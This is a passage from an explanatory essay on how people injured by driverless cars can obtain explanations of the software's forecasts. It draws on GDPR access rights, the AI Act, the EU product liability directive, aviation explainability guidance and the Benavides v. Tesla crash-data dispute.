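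An engineer might delete the crosswalk from the map, rerun the forecaster and find that the predicted probability of "crosses" falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The safety case then needs separate results for streets without crosswalks. If only 90 of the 3,000 approaches were on such streets, the same calculation supports a rate of only about 1 in 30 for them, so the evidence is too weak to extend the overall claim to those streets.

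Reruns like this one should carry the most weight in such an argument, but only for the scenes and software version tested. Attribution scores are more useful for deciding what to test next, and a model's written reasons should carry almost no weight until a rerun confirms them.

The argument can later be checked against data from cars on the road. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on warning signs of crashes, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

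Such indicators could give an authority an early reason to ask questions, but not the answers, because the indicators are calculated from movement alone. In the shared scene, the time to collision is 3 seconds whether the forecaster has given the pedestrian a sensible probability or has missed them entirely.

### What aviation asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is far more explicit. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning sets separate explainability objectives for people who need to understand a system during development or after an incident and for people who use it in operation.

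For the first group, an applicant should identify who needs explanations, why they need them, and which methods will provide them. The system should record the data needed to explain its behaviour afterwards. It should also monitor whether its inputs are within the limits it was designed for, and indicate the level of confidence in its output. For example, a car's forecaster would flag a street unlike any in its training recordings, which would help an investigator.

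For the second group, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, the guidance covers most of the questions that the experiments with passengers raised. An explanation should be clear and suit the user's expertise and the situation, and its timing should reflect the urgency. Users should be able to ask for more detail and to use the explanation to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The applicant should also make sure that the explanation is valid, which addresses the gap that Winikoff and colleagues found in the IEEE standard, although the applicant still has to choose a test for validity.

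In November 2025, EASA published a proposal to turn this work into formal specifications and accepted ways of complying with them. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A driverless car would belong in a more autonomous category, in which there is no pilot to receive an explanation.

The objectives therefore apply only partly to cars. An explanation that helps a pilot reject a bad recommendation directly improves safety, but in the shared scene nobody has time to overrule the planner. The objectives for operation would suit a remote operator who has to approve creeping past the pedestrian, or a safety driver during testing. The objectives for recording and later analysis would suit any car, and a manufacturer that met them could give an authority the 0.30.

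## What can an injured or affected person demand to know?

The person a car hits may never see the forecast that its manufacturer shows to an authority. Suppose that in the shared scene the forecaster gives "crosses" a probability of only 0.03, so the car holds its speed of 10 m/s. The pedestrian steps out when the car is 20 m away. The car starts to brake firmly, at 4 m/s², when it is 10 m away, and hits them at about 4.5 m/s ($\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 10}$). If it had started braking a quarter of a second earlier, it would have stopped in time. What the pedestrian can find out depends on where they live and which law they use.

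| Route | Who must answer | What the pedestrian could obtain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The company that controls the data | A copy of their personal data, and possibly the logic behind the braking | Normally within a month of asking |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody | Nothing | Never |
| EU product liability law | The manufacturer, once sued | Relevant evidence, if the claim is plausible | During the lawsuit |
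| American litigation | The company sued, and others who hold evidence | Documents, data and testimony | Before trial, sometimes after years of argument |

### Is braking a decision about the pedestrian?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. For those decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

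In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the score it disclosed showed very good credit, so its explanation didn't account for the refusal.

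The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

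For the pedestrian, such an answer might read, "The car used your position and speed over the previous two seconds. If you had been walking towards the road at 0.5 m/s, it would have started braking a second earlier." A company could produce this by rerunning the software, without understanding how the network works.

The right arguably covers braking. A collision affects a person more than losing a phone contract does, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's "behaviour, location or movements", which is almost exactly what a motion forecaster does. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Court read Article 22 broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. The Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself because another company would "draw strongly" on it, and a planner draws strongly on a forecast in the same way.

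On the other hand, the planner chooses the car's speed and doesn't grant or refuse the pedestrian anything, unlike the automated credit and recruitment decisions that the GDPR gives as examples. The forecaster may receive only positions and speeds, so the company could argue that it never processed data about an identifiable person. If Article 22 applied, it would also prohibit the planner's decision unless that decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A pedestrian has no contract with the company and hasn't given consent, so driverless cars would need a law that authorised their braking and protected the people whose movements they forecast.

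The case against applying Article 22 seems stronger for ordinary braking. After a crash, the effect on the person is hard to dismiss, but a court that applied Article 22 for that reason would have to accept that it covers the same kind of decision only when the outcome is bad.

The pedestrian may not need to win that argument to obtain the 0.03. In the Austrian case, the Court noted that the ordinary right of access covers a profile the company has generated itself. A stored forecast could count as the pedestrian's personal data in the same way, if they can identify themselves by giving the time and place of the crash. The forecast would show what the software predicted but not why, and the pedestrian couldn't obtain it if the company had already deleted it.

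Changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 could weaken both routes. They would rewrite Article 22 and narrow the definition of personal data for companies that can't identify the person concerned. They would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than data protection. A company might try to refuse a pedestrian's request on the grounds that it was meant to gather evidence for a lawsuit, and whether that worked could depend on the final wording.

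### A right to explanation that leaves out vehicles

Article 86 of the AI Act lets an affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The person must request these from the organisation that used the system, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

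However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The driving software in a car isn't on that list. The nearest entry, safety components for managing road traffic, belongs to the one category that Article 86 excludes. The Act also leaves the regulation of vehicles almost entirely to vehicle approval laws. The pedestrian therefore couldn't demand an explanation, although a remote operator who lost their job because of an AI system's performance rating could.

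### How complexity can help the claimant

Product liability law offers the pedestrian more. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless, and it counts software as a product. A company that builds cars for its own robotaxi service also counts as a manufacturer. Older cars stay under a 1985 directive, which lacks the new directive's disclosure duty and presumptions.

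A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

| What the pedestrian shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as video of them stepping out 20 m ahead of the car | The manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and the court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form |
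| The manufacturer has failed to disclose relevant evidence | The court presumes a defect |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned | The court presumes a defect |
| The car is defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The court presumes that the defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

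The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The pedestrian must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. In most cases, the right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market.

The last row of the table matters most for a neural forecaster. A forecast of 0.03 doesn't prove a defect, because some people standing at a kerb are very unlikely to cross. To show that the forecaster had gone wrong, the pedestrian's expert might have to explain a network that its own engineers can't fully explain. A recital to the directive cites the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty. The pedestrian would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as records showing that the same forecaster gave about 0.30 for people who had moved the same way.

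Suppose the court then presumes a defect. One manufacturer reruns the forecaster without the pedestrian's last movement, a step back from the kerb, and the predicted probability of the pedestrian entering the road rises from 0.03 to 0.30. The manufacturer can then explain that the forecast was low because the pedestrian had just stepped back, which is a good answer because stepping back is a sensible reason to expect somebody to stay. If another manufacturer can say only that the network produced 0.03, the presumption stands.

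The difference could be worth a lot of money. If the presumption applies in 100 claims and the evidence makes a defect 60% likely in each, a manufacturer that can always show when its car was not defective would pay in about 60, while one that never can would pay in all 100.

The incentive is weaker when the claimant can't show that a defect is likely, which may happen often if recorders don't store forecasts. A manufacturer may then be better off if it has never studied its forecaster's mistakes, as with Britain's offence of withholding safety information. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and that arguably excludes a rerun that nobody has performed.

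A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may remove this defence for some products. This defence should be hard to use for a fault that a few simple reruns would have exposed. A court can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was partly at fault, so evidence the pedestrian obtains may count against them.

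### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, injured people rely mainly on discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery can be slow even when the evidence exists, as it was in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The verdict in that case concerns Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, rather than a fully self-driving car.

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. His Tesla drove through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in an earlier trial over another crash, the plaintiff was the car's own driver, who had been drinking, and the jury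 cleared Tesla.

The car's computer had bundled its crash data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The timeline below combines *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) with *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post).

| Date | What happened to the snapshot |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends it to Tesla within moments of the crash, then marks its own copy for deletion |
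| About June 2019 | A Tesla technician tells a police investigator that the data from the car are corrupted |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin to request crash data |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more car log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the car's computers from the police |
| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovers the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it |
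| April 2025 | The judge orders Tesla to pay the costs that its failure caused |

The hacker found the file within minutes. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers. Tesla said it had searched diligently and made a mistake. The judge found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence.

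The recovered data produced a video of what the software had detected and planned. The software detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 m) away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The planned path went straight through the SUV. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims could be true, so the jury still had to decide how to divide the blame.

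In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that the dispute over the data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. It quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, and the judge had ruled that the handling of the data couldn't justify those damages. But if she was right, the jury awarded more in damages against Tesla for its handling of one file than for the crash.

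The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The appeal was pending in July 2026, when business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting Tesla. A different judge, in a separate Florida lawsuit that Electrek had covered earlier, found that Tesla had committed "willful" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* mistakenly attributes that finding and the related sanctions to the trial judge in this case.

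A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises Tesla owners to have their insurer hold a wrecked car until they know what happened. An injured pedestrian doesn't own the car, so they would have to ask the police, the company or a court to preserve it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened access. If he is right, future claimants will depend even more on what companies hand over.

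### Does responsibility require reasons?

One view is that compensation should not depend on explaining why the system failed. A dog's owner can owe compensation for a bite even if nobody knows why the dog bit. By the same reasoning, a company that puts a motion-prediction system on the road should pay for its failures, whatever caused them. On this view, the injured person needs someone who is obliged to pay, records that can't be quietly deleted, and payment soon enough to be useful.

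Britain has already adopted much of this approach. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect. This also keeps companies from benefiting when their systems are hard to explain, as they could if compensation depended on finding out why the forecaster failed.

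The opposing view is that a responsible party must be answerable, meaning that it can say why it acted and face criticism for it. A company that only has to pay can treat injuries as a running cost. Defenders of liability reply that high enough payments will push the company to fix the fault. This incentive works best for common faults. If a forecaster makes most of its mistakes with wheelchair users, separate insurers could pay every claim without anybody noticing the pattern. A fault in a forecaster, unlike a dog's temperament, is present in every copy, so future victims also have an interest in knowing the reason.

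Some injured people also want an account for its own sake. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla because they wanted the public to know how, in their view, it had deceived them. They are only two people, but full private compensation would not have given them what they wanted.

The dispute arises partly because it is unclear whose reasons are at issue. A court can ask the people who set the planner's cost weights, chose the tests and approved the release for their reasons, and it doesn't need to understand the network to do so. The neural forecaster itself has no reasons of the kind a driver has, and blaming it serves no useful purpose.

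Florida law already requires more explanation as the consequences become more serious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two tests for a defect. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which a jury can decide without knowing why it failed. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which requires a counterfactual. Punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the jury must also consider what people at the company knew.

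It seems right that a pedestrian with a broken leg shouldn't have to wait for an explanation of the system's decision before receiving compensation, but that a court can't fairly call anyone careless without one.

### Trade secrets and convenient explanations

Companies reasonably worry that a lawsuit could expose their software to rivals. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. National law can't replace that decision with a general rule excluding trade secrets. Under the product liability directive, courts must also consider trade secrets when they order disclosure, and can take measures to keep them confidential.

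The pedestrian rarely needs the network's millions of numbers. An independent expert could run the version of it used in the crash on the company's computers, make the changes that the pedestrian's lawyers ask for, and report only the resulting forecasts and plans. The pedestrian would have to trust the expert, and the work might cost more than a minor injury claim is worth.

A more serious objection is that the company explaining the crash is usually the one that would have to pay for it. It could run several attribution methods and show the court only the most favorable result. The court should therefore give little weight to an attribution score on its own, particularly because attributions can differ between retrained copies of the same forecaster.

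Human drivers also give self-serving accounts, and courts test them by cross-examination. A driver can't prove a claim like "I would have stopped if they had been facing the road", but a company that has kept the software and the inputs from the crash can quickly test a similar claim about its vehicle. A court should be suspicious of a company that refuses to run the test.
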